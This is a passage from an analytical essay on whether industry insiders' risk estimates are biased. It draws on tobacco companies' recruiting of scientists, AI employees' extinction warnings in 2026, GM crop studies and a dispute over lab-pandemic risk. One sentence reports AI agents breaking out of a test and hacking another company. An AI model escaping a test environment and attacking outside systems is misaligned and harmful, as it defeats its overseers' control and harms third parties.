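Lawsuits in the 1990s forced American tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents. They include a 1978 report in which the Roper polling organisation advised the industry's trade association, the Tobacco Institute, to develop and publicise credible medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless. Company scientists had little credibility on the subject. According to a Tobacco Institute document from 1988, even professional consultants lost credibility by being willing to work for tobacco, though academics lost less. By then the Institute had 14 academics working on second-hand smoke, eight of whom it had taken on in the previous three months.

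The clearest description of the recruiting comes from notes that Sharon Boyse, a scientist at British American Tobacco, took at an industry meeting in London in February 1988. Philip Morris was explaining a plan, known internally as Project Whitecoat, that it had drawn up with its lawyers at Covington & Burling. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science* reproduces long passages from the notes. Philip Morris began by asking a couple of scientists in each country to list possible consultants, ideally people with no previous connection to tobacco companies and no awkward record on whether smoking harms smokers. The project's coordinating scientists, or the lawyers, then asked the candidates whether they were interested in indoor air quality, without mentioning tobacco. They obtained CVs and filtered out obvious "anti-smokers" and people with "unsuitable backgrounds". According to the notes, they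 asked those who remained for a genuine opinion as independent consultants. Philip Morris's own scientists would set the general direction of research, and lawyers would remove sensitive areas.

This is referral sampling with a filter added, and it can produce an unrepresentative group of honest scientists before anyone has changed their mind or received any money. Suppose 20 of the 100 qualified scientists in a country doubt that passive smoking is harmful. If the CV check removes three-quarters of the other 80, doubters make up half of the 40 who remain.

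In Asia, where the companies spent $3.9 million on a similar programme between 1989 and 1994, recruits learned more at the start. Covington & Burling hired a Washington consultancy to identify candidates and sent two recruiters to meet them. The recruiters described the project in broad terms and explained its connection to the industry only to scientists who seemed interested, leaving them a pack of reading material. One recruit in Hong Kong proposed to act as a buffer, so that a better-known colleague could bill the recruit for any work and avoid formally joining the group.

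The industry's influence on consultants continued after they were selected. The lawyers held a training workshop in Bangkok in June 1989, and the following year they reported that some consultants were ready to make arguments they had previously been "unwilling to make". They credited "care and feeding" and practical training. In 1997, Philip Morris commissioned a review of sudden infant death syndrome from a consultant, Frank Sullivan. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* reports that his first draft found smoking before birth and smoking after birth to be independent risk factors. Sullivan changed this conclusion after receiving comments from the company and meeting its scientific executives. The gap that Barnes and Bero measured therefore probably reflects incentive and disclosure effects as well as selection effects, and nobody has worked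 out how much each contributes.

The companies also influenced which questions scientists studied. In 1988 three of them founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. Between 1989 and 1993 it gave $11.2 million to projects that a board of scientific advisers had reviewed, and 70% of these concerned pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It gave another $4 million to projects that a board of tobacco executives had reviewed. Almost two-thirds of those concerned second-hand smoke, but most measured how much smoke people breathed in, not what it did to them. A scientist with a grant to study another pollutant could do excellent, independent work and still help draw attention away from cigarettes.

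### Why outsiders can be hard to identify

By the definitions used here, a professor who takes consulting fees from a cigarette company is not an outsider, but an organiser who checks only where people work would count the professor as one. The recruiting programmes depended on that mistake. In 1990 the law firm Covington & Burling claimed that one of its European consultants was advising a committee of the House of Commons and that another had become an editor of *The Lancet*. The firm had reason to exaggerate its success to the client paying for the project, but the claims show that it valued consultants in positions where other people would look for independent advice.

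Conferences could mislead a panel's organiser in the same way. Bero reports a comparison of 297 articles from symposia on passive smoking with a random sample of 100 journal articles. Authors with tobacco ties had written 35% of the symposium articles but only 6% of the journal articles. Of the symposium articles, 46% supported the industry's position that tobacco smoke was not harmful, compared with 20% of the journal articles, and 22% disclosed their funding, compared with 60%. The industry had sponsored six of the 11 symposia, and two of those six did not disclose this. If an organiser had recruited from lists of conference speakers, the companies' choices would have shaped the panel even if the organiser had never contacted a tobacco company.

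A disclosure can also be true but tell the reader very little. In 1995 an industry consultant published a Japanese study of smokers' spouses as its sole author and acknowledged financial support from several tobacco companies. Internal documents showed that Covington & Burling had managed the project and that an industry scientist had supervised it. One of the original Japanese investigators, who had not known about the publication, still had the data. He reported that the article omitted results that did not support its argument and that the full data changed its conclusion.

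Tobacco companies sometimes simply asked to be heard. The US Food and Drug Administration had commissioned a report from the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* describes how Philip Morris approached the committee writing it. The company pointed out that Canada's expert committees had included industry scientists and argued that all stakeholders should take part. The committee invited several companies to share information. The companies' legal and regulatory staff helped prepare the messages, and the companies were satisfied with the report. A committee that hears only a prepared presentation does not get the records and calculations that make insiders useful witnesses.

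### What the companies knew

In August 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the main American cigarette companies had broken civil racketeering laws by deceiving the public. Kessler (2006) also found that the companies had privately recognised the growing evidence that smoking causes disease before 1964, when the Surgeon General reported a scientific consensus. Their joint campaign to deny the link began in the 1950s and included a 1954 newspaper advertisement stating that there was no proof that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Four years later, three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American companies and laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met, some of whom worked outside the industry, believed that smoking causes lung cancer.

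The ruling reached a similar conclusion about passive smoking. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* quotes its finding that the companies "have publicly denied what they internally acknowledged". In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential Japanese study linking lung cancer in non-smoking wives to their husbands' smoking, and the Tobacco Institute attacked it as mistaken. In a memo that year, a lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that the scientific director of the German industry's association thought Hirayama was right and that the Institute knew it. The account is second-hand, but the lawyer had no obvious reason to invent it. A German laboratory owned by Philip Morris also found that the smoke drifting from a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but the company did not publish the result.

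Kessler also held lawyers responsible. They had told scientists what research to do and what to avoid, according to a passage quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that the 1,653-page ruling imposed only minor penalties because an appeal court had limited what the judge could order. Philip Morris said the law and the evidence did not support the ruling. In 2009, a three-judge appeal panel unanimously upheld the finding of liability and almost all of the remedies, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

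The companies' private records fit the critics' argument less neatly than the critics might expect. If hiring and resignation had removed everyone who thought cigarettes were dangerous, the companies' scientists would have believed the denials, but at least some did not. The last filter, control over what people could say in public, mattered most. An anonymous survey of company scientists in 1958 might have given a more accurate answer than any spokesperson did, while a panel of the industry's approved academics in 1990 would probably have given a worse one. The evidence for this is limited to a few frank memos that lawyers and researchers picked out because they were revealing, so it does not show what most of the staff thought.

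### How far the comparison extends

Tobacco companies were disputing a harm that researchers could measure. In 1998 a European study organised by the International Agency for Research on Cancer reported that lung cancer risk was 16% higher among non-smokers married to smokers, and 17% higher among those exposed to smoke at work. The increases are modest, but together with other evidence we can now conclude from them that the reviews finding no harm were wrong. Nobody can yet check estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe in this way, so if industry-affiliated and independent experts gave different estimates, the difference would not show which group was mistaken.

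Most people who take part in elicitations also seem to mean what they say, as many bankers apparently did when they judged mortgage risks before the 2008 crisis. Nothing suggests that the Livermore earthquake experts or the Anthropic staff gave figures they didn't believe. It would be unfair to suspect such people of lying because cigarette companies lied. Tobacco may not even be typical of industries with something to hide. It is the best-documented case because courts opened its files, and Bero notes that outsiders have no comparable access to most other industries.

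Even in the tobacco case, a tie to the industry did not prove bad faith. In 2003 the epidemiologists James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat published a long-term study of Californians in the *BMJ* that did not support a causal link between passive smoking and death. The Center for Indoor Air Research had paid for the later stages after a state programme refused further support. Enstrom said he took industry money because he could not get equivalent funds elsewhere. The American Cancer Society's head epidemiologist called the study industry disinformation. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Much of what we’ve been told about secondhand smoke is wrong* (2024), one of the two men objects to being portrayed as a corrupt agent and says that critics rarely referred to the study's data. If both men were sincere, their case shows how funding can amplify a minority view without changing anyone's mind. Their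 sincerity would not make the study right, nor would it change the result of a count like Barnes and Bero's.

Screening can bias a panel even when its members are sincere, since Philip Morris's CV check worked on people who gave genuine opinions. A company can create the same bias unintentionally by sending its most confident engineers to a panel. Conflict-of-interest rules that cover only money would miss this, so an organiser also needs to know who drew up the list of candidates and who was left off.

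Philip Morris also tried to set the standards of evidence, lobbying in Europe in the 1990s for mandatory rules of "good epidemiological practice". One proposed rule would have required policymakers to disregard any relative risk below 2.0, meaning less than a doubling of the usual rate of disease. The European lung cancer result, a 16% increase, is a relative risk of 1.16, so the rule would have excluded it however carefully researchers had measured it. The European Union had not adopted such a rule by late 2000. In an elicitation, whoever words the question or sets the threshold for concern can similarly influence the outcome without choosing any of the panel's members.

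The tobacco record gives much less guidance on the size or direction of insiders' bias elsewhere. The odds ratio of 88 comes from reviews of one subject during an organised campaign, so it cannot be used to correct a survey of engineers. Cigarette companies had a simple interest in persuading people that their product was safe, whereas AI companies may also gain from a reputation for building something powerful.

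## The case that AI insiders overstate the danger

Cigarette companies publicly denied a danger that some of their own scientists recognised. Many AI employees, by contrast, say publicly that the technology they are building could kill everyone, and sceptics think they exaggerate. If the sceptics are right, adjusting insiders' risk estimates upwards, as the tobacco case suggests, would make those estimates less accurate.

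### Reasons to expect exaggeration

People who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to join an AI company than people who expect progress to stall. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, points out that many insiders bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right about its abilities. He thinks they now expect too much from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also describes staff, particularly at Anthropic, as working with "a religious energy", and argues that working inside such a company distorts anyone's judgement. Early believers joining is a selection effect, while the influence of colleagues is closer to an incentive effect, although it works more through shared belief than pay. Lambert accepts that the fears are sincere, but he considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing.

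Selection of this kind can raise risk estimates even if the recruits are no gloomier than anyone else. The chance of a catastrophe from very powerful AI is the chance that someone builds such AI, multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that someone will build it, insiders think 90%, and both groups think that, once built, it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The outsiders' overall estimate is 3% and the insiders' is 9%. The whole gap comes from a disagreement about technical progress, and the insiders might be right about that.

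Other critics focus on money and attention. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls this "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power, and complains that journalists repeat round-number probabilities without asking for evidence. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong, which conflicts with Lambert's view of their record. Some of Jones's examples of failed predictions, such as the end of spam and a man on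 Mars, came from technology executives talking about other subjects, so they are weak evidence against AI researchers' forecasts about AI.

Warnings could also help large companies shape the law. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* explains how this might work. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside safety reviewers, common industry standards and eventually global agreements, with strict limits on chip exports to countries and companies that would not take part. Expensive standards and scarce chips could stop smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones. A slowdown would also let the leading companies recover their spending and give them a convenient excuse if progress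 stalled. This argument offers a motive for executives who lobby for rules, but it explains less convincingly why an individual engineer would give a high probability of catastrophe.

Safety researchers have a more personal stake, since their jobs exist because employers take the risk seriously. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, wrote that thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone had been "literally my day job". Someone with that job would have much to lose by concluding that the danger was negligible, and someone who already thought so would probably never have applied. However, the same suspicion could apply to earthquake specialists, even though earthquakes are a real danger.

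### Reasons to expect the opposite

Staff at leading AI companies are often paid partly in shares, which would lose value if fear of AI led to strict regulation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post about whether to take a job at a leading AI company, argues that financial incentives "push hard for downplaying" the long-term consequences. Competition has a similar effect, because people who believe a less careful rival would otherwise win have a reason to see their own company's risks as acceptable.

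Selection may also leave AI companies with fewer worried people. In a late 2025 comment on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao guessed that many people who fear extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who do join often leave because of stress. He thought the "vast majority" of staff did not take the risk of extinction seriously. This was one person's impression of one company, before the alarming incidents of 2026, but it contradicts the view that the workforce is full of people who fear extinction.

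Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives and senior researchers moderate their language for the press but express fear in private. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that they talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly frightened. Both accounts depend on who chose to confide in the person reporting them, and colleagues who thought the fears absurd might not have sought out Coxon or a journalist to say so.

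Two writers answer the charge of marketing by pointing out how early the warnings began. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, had published papers on the danger by 2008, long before there was an AI product to advertise. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the fear did not start as a sales pitch, but it does not weaken the self-selection argument, which holds that people with these beliefs founded the companies and then hired others like themselves.

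Alexander's other main argument is that experts without ties to big companies are just as concerned. He cites a 2024 survey of mostly academic researchers in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10% or more. If that comparison holds up, worry may have little to do with who chooses to join an AI company.

### What the signatures of July 2026 can show

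On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI. The statement contains no probability estimate and does not mention extinction. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

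The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,171 and then, according to the blogger Simon Willison, to 1,324. A signature is weak evidence of how worried the signatory is. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a Google employee, Danny Sawyer, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a planned response to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, mainly wanted people to recognise that they might need to coordinate.

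The signatories were volunteers, and the organisers' list does not show how many people could have signed but did not. The share of staff who signed is the share who agreed multiplied by the share of those who then signed, and only the product is visible. A copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 330 signatories from OpenAI. *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (Axios, 2026) put OpenAI's workforce at fewer than 10,000 in February. If it was 10,000 in July, 3.3% had signed. That figure is equally consistent with 3.3% of staff agreeing and all of them signing, or with everyone agreeing and one in thirty signing.

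Google's 191 signatories are about 0.1% of the nearly 200,000 people at its parent company, Alphabet, but most of those people do not build frontier models, so the relevant workforce is much smaller. Anthropic supplied 533 names, or 47% of the list, but signing was easier at some companies than at others, so this doesn't mean that its staff are the most worried. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were agreeing with their employers, since both companies endorsed the statement, Amodei signed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At Meta, by contrast, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an attack on doom-laden talk about AI on the same day, as Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports. Signing may therefore have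 taken more conviction for Meta's 62 signatories, although the company's chief AI scientist was among them.

An earlier petition suggests how much the number of insiders who sign a statement can depend on what it asks for and who sponsors it. In October 2025 campaigners called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current Anthropic employees among the signatories, four from OpenAI and five from Google DeepMind, but none of those companies' leaders. Nine months later, the numbers for a second statement were in the hundreds. Part of the increase may reflect real alarm, since OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company in July.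 But the second statement asked for much less and had the employers' support.

### A resignation and two estimates of 10%

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. He was describing what his colleagues believe is possible, and he gave no probability. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received his first shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up the shares is better evidence of sincerity than words alone, though it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. He also kept his OpenAI shares, which might rise or fall in value if people believed him.

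Two filters determine which departing AI company employees the public hears about. First, they must choose to explain why they left, and those who find talk of extinction silly have little reason to resign in protest over it. Second, journalists and readers must take notice. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that others had said much the same before without comparable attention, and Lambert notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting. Not all public resignations are about extinction. Tech Brew (2026) reported that, among several researchers who quit in one week in February 2026, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic citing AI as one of several connected crises.

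Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon's post within hours. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He volunteered this view rather than being sampled from a staff list, and his reply spread because of his job and the number in it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected other replies for an article about experts sounding the alarm. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, called the pace of progress terrifying but said he did not know his probability of literal extinction. A collection of quoted percentages would leave out Wolfe and anyone else unwilling to give a number.

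Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high". He said this in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade was collecting testimonials for a project meant to help worried researchers reach the public. A project that recruits people to express concern will collect estimates from concerned people, even if every estimate is honest.

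The two 10% estimates may describe different views. Hubinger's covers ten years, while Nanda's was reported without a time limit. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over one decade would become 41% over five decades. Both men also gave 10% as a minimum, not a best estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

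Coxon, Hubinger and Nanda had all signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so treating the statement, the resignation and the estimates as separate pieces of evidence would count the same three people twice. Together, this evidence shows that some well-informed insiders hold these fears, which the public had reason to doubt when only executives were voicing them. How common the fears are among insiders cannot be determined from it.

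### What each explanation predicts

The competing explanations lead to different predictions about people at different career stages. In the table, "worried" refers to a person's own estimate of the danger, and each row describes what would happen if only that explanation applied.

| Explanation | People joining | People staying | People leaving | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believers join | More worried than similar people who take other jobs | Little change over time | Just as worried afterwards | Less worried than insiders |
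| Worried people stay away or quit | Less worried than similar people who turn the job down | Individuals don't change, but the average falls as worried colleagues leave | More worried than those who stay, and already so before leaving | More worried than insiders |
| Hype and safety careers pay | Typical on arrival | Worry grows, especially among those with most to gain | Worry fades once they have no stake | Less worried than insiders |
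| Shares and competition reward calm | Typical on arrival | Worry shrinks | Worry grows after they leave and sell their shares | More worried than insiders |
| Staff are guarded in public | Typical on arrival | More worried in private than in public | Speak more strongly, but believe the same as before | Close to insiders' private answers |
| Insiders know more | Views change after they see unreleased models | Views follow the models' behaviour | Keep their views until their knowledge is out of date | Move towards insiders' views when companies publish the evidence |

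A single case rarely distinguishes between these explanations. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His decision to join despite that worry fits the first row, but Gao's colleagues, who were worried and quit, fit the second. Both patterns could exist in the same company, and the average worker's view would depend on which was more common.

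After Coxon resigned, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the reason may be that senior employees have seen more evidence. But they may also have joined early, when a small company attracted mainly believers, or they may gain more from hype because they own more shares. The pattern is harder to reconcile with the idea that owning shares gives employees a reason to play down the danger, unless some other effect outweighs it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same employees about the danger when they join and again after several years, ideally in private.

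### Opposing biases need not cancel

Pressures that raise insiders' estimates and pressures that lower them will leave the average about right only if they are equally strong, and nobody has measured them. Even if they did balance across a whole workforce, they might not balance among the people who speak.

Suppose an unbiased judge would put a risk at 10%. A company has 100 safety researchers, whose careers push their estimates up to 20%, and 900 other employees, whose shares push theirs down to 9%. The average across the company is 10.1%, very close to the unbiased estimate. Suppose also that half of the safety researchers share their views in public, but only one in twenty of the other employees does. The public then hears from 50 safety researchers and 45 other employees, and the average of their estimates is 14.8%. If the company instead chose its spokespeople only from the other 900,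 the average would be 9%.

The biases may also affect different questions. A reputation for building something powerful could lead staff to overstate what future AI might do to humanity, while pressure to launch a model could lead the same people to understate that model's risk. Hubinger was answering the first kind of question, and the sixteen Anthropic employees who assessed Claude Opus 4.6 were answering something closer to the second. A regulator who lowered every insider's estimate to correct for hype could approve a model whose risk its makers had already underestimated.

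## Do insiders and outsiders answer the same question differently?

Critics thinking of the tobacco industry expect insiders to give lower estimates of danger than outsiders, while sceptics about AI warnings expect insiders to give higher ones. Testing either claim requires asking people with different employers the same question. Few researchers have done this, and most of them measured attitudes or conclusions rather than probabilities. The best evidence comes from biotechnology.

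### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants into which scientists have directly inserted DNA, usually to make them resist insects or survive weedkiller. For *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007) interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists about growing these crops outdoors. Each scientist sorted 36 statements on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Only one statement could go at each end, so they had to show what mattered most to them. A statistical procedure then grouped scientists who had sorted the statements similarly.

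Two groups emerged. The 31 scientists in the cautious group agreed most strongly that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to predict the risk. The 25 in the favourable group agreed most strongly that current GM crops raise the same kinds of environmental issue as conventional ones. The groups seldom took opposite sides on a statement. More often, one felt strongly and the other was close to neutral. They did disagree over whether present knowledge is enough to judge environmental safety and whether research by industry deserves confidence.

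Funding divided the groups sharply. Of the 17 scientists with any money from the GM industry, 16 were in the favourable group, compared with nine of the 39 who had only public money. But the two sets of scientists also had different training. All 13 ecologists were cautious, and none of them had industry money, so the simple comparison partly sets ecologists against molecular biologists. The breakdown that Kvakkestad and colleagues published makes it possible to narrow the comparison in steps:

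| Scientists compared | Favourable, with industry money | Favourable, public money only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 16 of 17 (94%) | 9 of 39 (23%) | 71 points |
| Molecular biologists | 15 of 16 (94%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 44 points |
| Molecular biologists at universities | 5 of 6 (83%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 13 points |

The last gap is too small to mean much, because it would reverse if one of the six changed sides. The third row excludes ten company employees counted in the second, who were all favourable, and four people at a non-commercial foundation, who all studied risks and were cautious. Most of the gap among molecular biologists therefore came from people whose employer had a definite role in the debate. Industry grants made little visible difference among university scientists.

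The study included six conventional plant breeders. The four who worked for a breeding company that did not use gene technology were all cautious about GM crops, while the two at universities were favourable. Working for a company evidently does not make everyone favourable to GM crops, and what the company sells may matter more. With only six people, this is weak evidence.

### Studies of GM food

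In *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*, Diels, Cunha and colleagues (2011) looked at published results instead of attitudes. They searched two databases for studies of the health risks or nutritional value of GM food and animal feed, and ended up with 94. Two people independently judged whether each article's conclusions favoured the product. A third, who did not see those judgements, recorded who had employed the authors and who had paid for the work.

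| Tie to a company that would benefit | Favourable | Unfavourable | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| An author worked for one | 41 | 0 | 100% |
| No author did | 39 | 12 | 76% |
| One funded the study | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| None did, according to the declared funding | 29 | 8 | 78% |

The difference for employment was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the difference for funding was not (p = 0.631). This resembles the pattern among the Scandinavian molecular biologists, but the evidence on funding is very limited. Only 45 of the 94 articles declared who had paid for them, including just seven of the 41 with a company author. The comparison includes only six articles with a funding conflict, so it could easily have missed a real effect of funding.

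The articles also tested different products in different ways, so their authors were not answering exactly the same question. Companies may have chosen to study products they already expected to pass. The comparison cannot show which authors were right. If every product was safe, the company authors' uniformly favourable findings were correct and the 12 unfavourable articles were wrong.

A later review in *Nature Biotechnology* limits how large the gap could be. According to ISAAA's *Conflict of Interests and Evidence Base for GM Crops Safety Research*, a newsletter item from an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology, fewer than 5% of the papers in that review had negative outcomes, and 58.3% had no conflict of interest. Even if every negative paper came from authors without a conflict, fewer than 9% of those authors' papers would be negative. The affiliation gap in that collection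 must therefore be under nine percentage points, compared with 24 for employment in the collection that Diels and colleagues studied.

### The chance of a laboratory pandemic

Scientists have disagreed far more widely about engineered influenza viruses. H5N1 bird flu has killed around 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely passes between people. By 2012, Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two coronaviruses more harmful or contagious in mammals.

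Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated how likely such work was to cause a pandemic. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, responded with a calculation for his own laboratory. He was an insider who declared that he worked in the field and was an inventor on a related patent. Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Inglesby, who worked at a health security centre, did not do these experiments but had already publicly opposed them.

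Both sides multiplied the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads out of control. For the first number, Lipsitch and Inglesby used records from US government laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, where there were three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work. At 2,000 hours a year, that is three infections in about 317 years of full-time work, or roughly a 1% chance per worker per year. For the second number, they used a range of 5% to 60% from models of how flu spreads. Multiplying the two gives a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic for each year that one person works full time.

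They then estimated the deaths by assuming that the new virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past flu pandemics did, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. For a population of seven billion, that gives 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The article gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a mistake, since 17 million fits the calculation better.

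Fouchier began with a different record, covering everyone in the United States with permission to handle certain dangerous pathogens. It contained no viral infections in 70,000 person-years, so he put the risk below 1 in 70,000. He then lowered that figure to account for each of his laboratory's precautions. The table compares each side's highest figure for the risk per worker per year.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Contribution to the gap |
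|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection in the accident record | 1 in 100 | 1 in 70,000 | × 700 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | No reduction | Divide by 10 | × 10 |
| Vaccinating staff | No reduction | Divide by 2.9 | × 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No reduction | Divide by 5 | × 5 |
| Chance that an infection spreads, before precautions | 60% | 60% | × 1 |
| Treated and vaccinated staff shed less virus | No reduction | Divide by 100 | × 100 |
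| Quarantine | No reduction | Divide by 100 | × 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No reduction | Divide by 2 | × 2 |
| Chance of a pandemic | 6 in 1,000 | 3 in a trillion | × 2 billion |

Ten people had access to Fouchier's laboratory, which makes the chance of an escape 3 in 100 billion a year, or one every 33 billion years. He called this negligible because the Earth is only about five billion years old.

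The accident record and the two reductions by a factor of 100 account for most of the gap. Multiplied together, these three inputs contribute a factor of seven million, while everything else contributes a factor of less than 300.

The choice of accident record matters because someone with permission to enter a laboratory may seldom go in. In Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, the two critics argued that hours worked are a better measure. They also objected to the way Fouchier had treated a record with no viral infections. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of seeing none in n person-years is

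(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np)

which falls to 5% when np is about 3. A clean record of 70,000 person-years is therefore compatible with a risk of up to 3 in 70,000, three times Fouchier's limit. But the critics' own choice of record mattered too. Their first article also used a count of four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, about 0.2% per laboratory per year. On that basis, the gap between their highest estimate and Fouchier's for his whole laboratory shrinks from two billion to about 40 million.

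The two reductions of 100 are harder to defend. Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated from clinical evidence that drugs and vaccination would together make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious. For quarantine, Fouchier assumed that an exposed worker would meet at most one person instead of the usual hundred or so. But quarantine works only if someone notices the exposure. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed and spreads as easily as the critics assumed. Even if the precautions stopped every other infection, they would cut the risk only tenfold, not ten-thousandfold. One unnoticed infection would defeat several safeguards at once, as the cable fire at Browns Ferry did.

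The critics also pointed to three accidents that had recently come to light at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In each, staff had sent material out of a secure laboratory without realising it was dangerous. That laboratory's sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff do not protect people in the laboratory that receives the material.

Fouchier also complained, reasonably, that his critics had applied the record of ordinary laboratories to one with unusually strict precautions, so part of the gap arises because the two sides were answering different questions. Lipsitch and Inglesby had acknowledged that better containment might make their estimate too high and that the virus might kill fewer than 1% of those it infected. They also gave reasons the estimate might be too low, such as weaker safety rules in some other countries.

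The dispute also shows that an insider may have reasons to push an estimate in either direction. When Fouchier first discussed the ferret experiments in public, he described the result as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In 2015, when he was arguing for the work to restart, he said that the virus would probably spread poorly between people. New evidence might justify the change, but the experiment is also easier to permit if the virus is harmless, even though the discovery is more important if it is dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that the experiments are also less useful for predicting pandemics if adaptation to ferrets is a poor guide to what happens in people.

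A later estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific fell between those of the two sides. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports it as a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States. When the funding pause began, officials had identified 18 projects it might cover. If each counted as one laboratory, the critics' rate per laboratory would imply a chance of about 0.2% to 2% a year, which is above Gryphon's range. Fouchier's highest figure would imply about 1 in 2 billion a year, and even Gryphon's lowest estimate is almost 40,000 times higher. On this rough comparison, the outsiders were too pessimistic, but the insider's estimate was much further from the independent one.

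### Chemicals and energy

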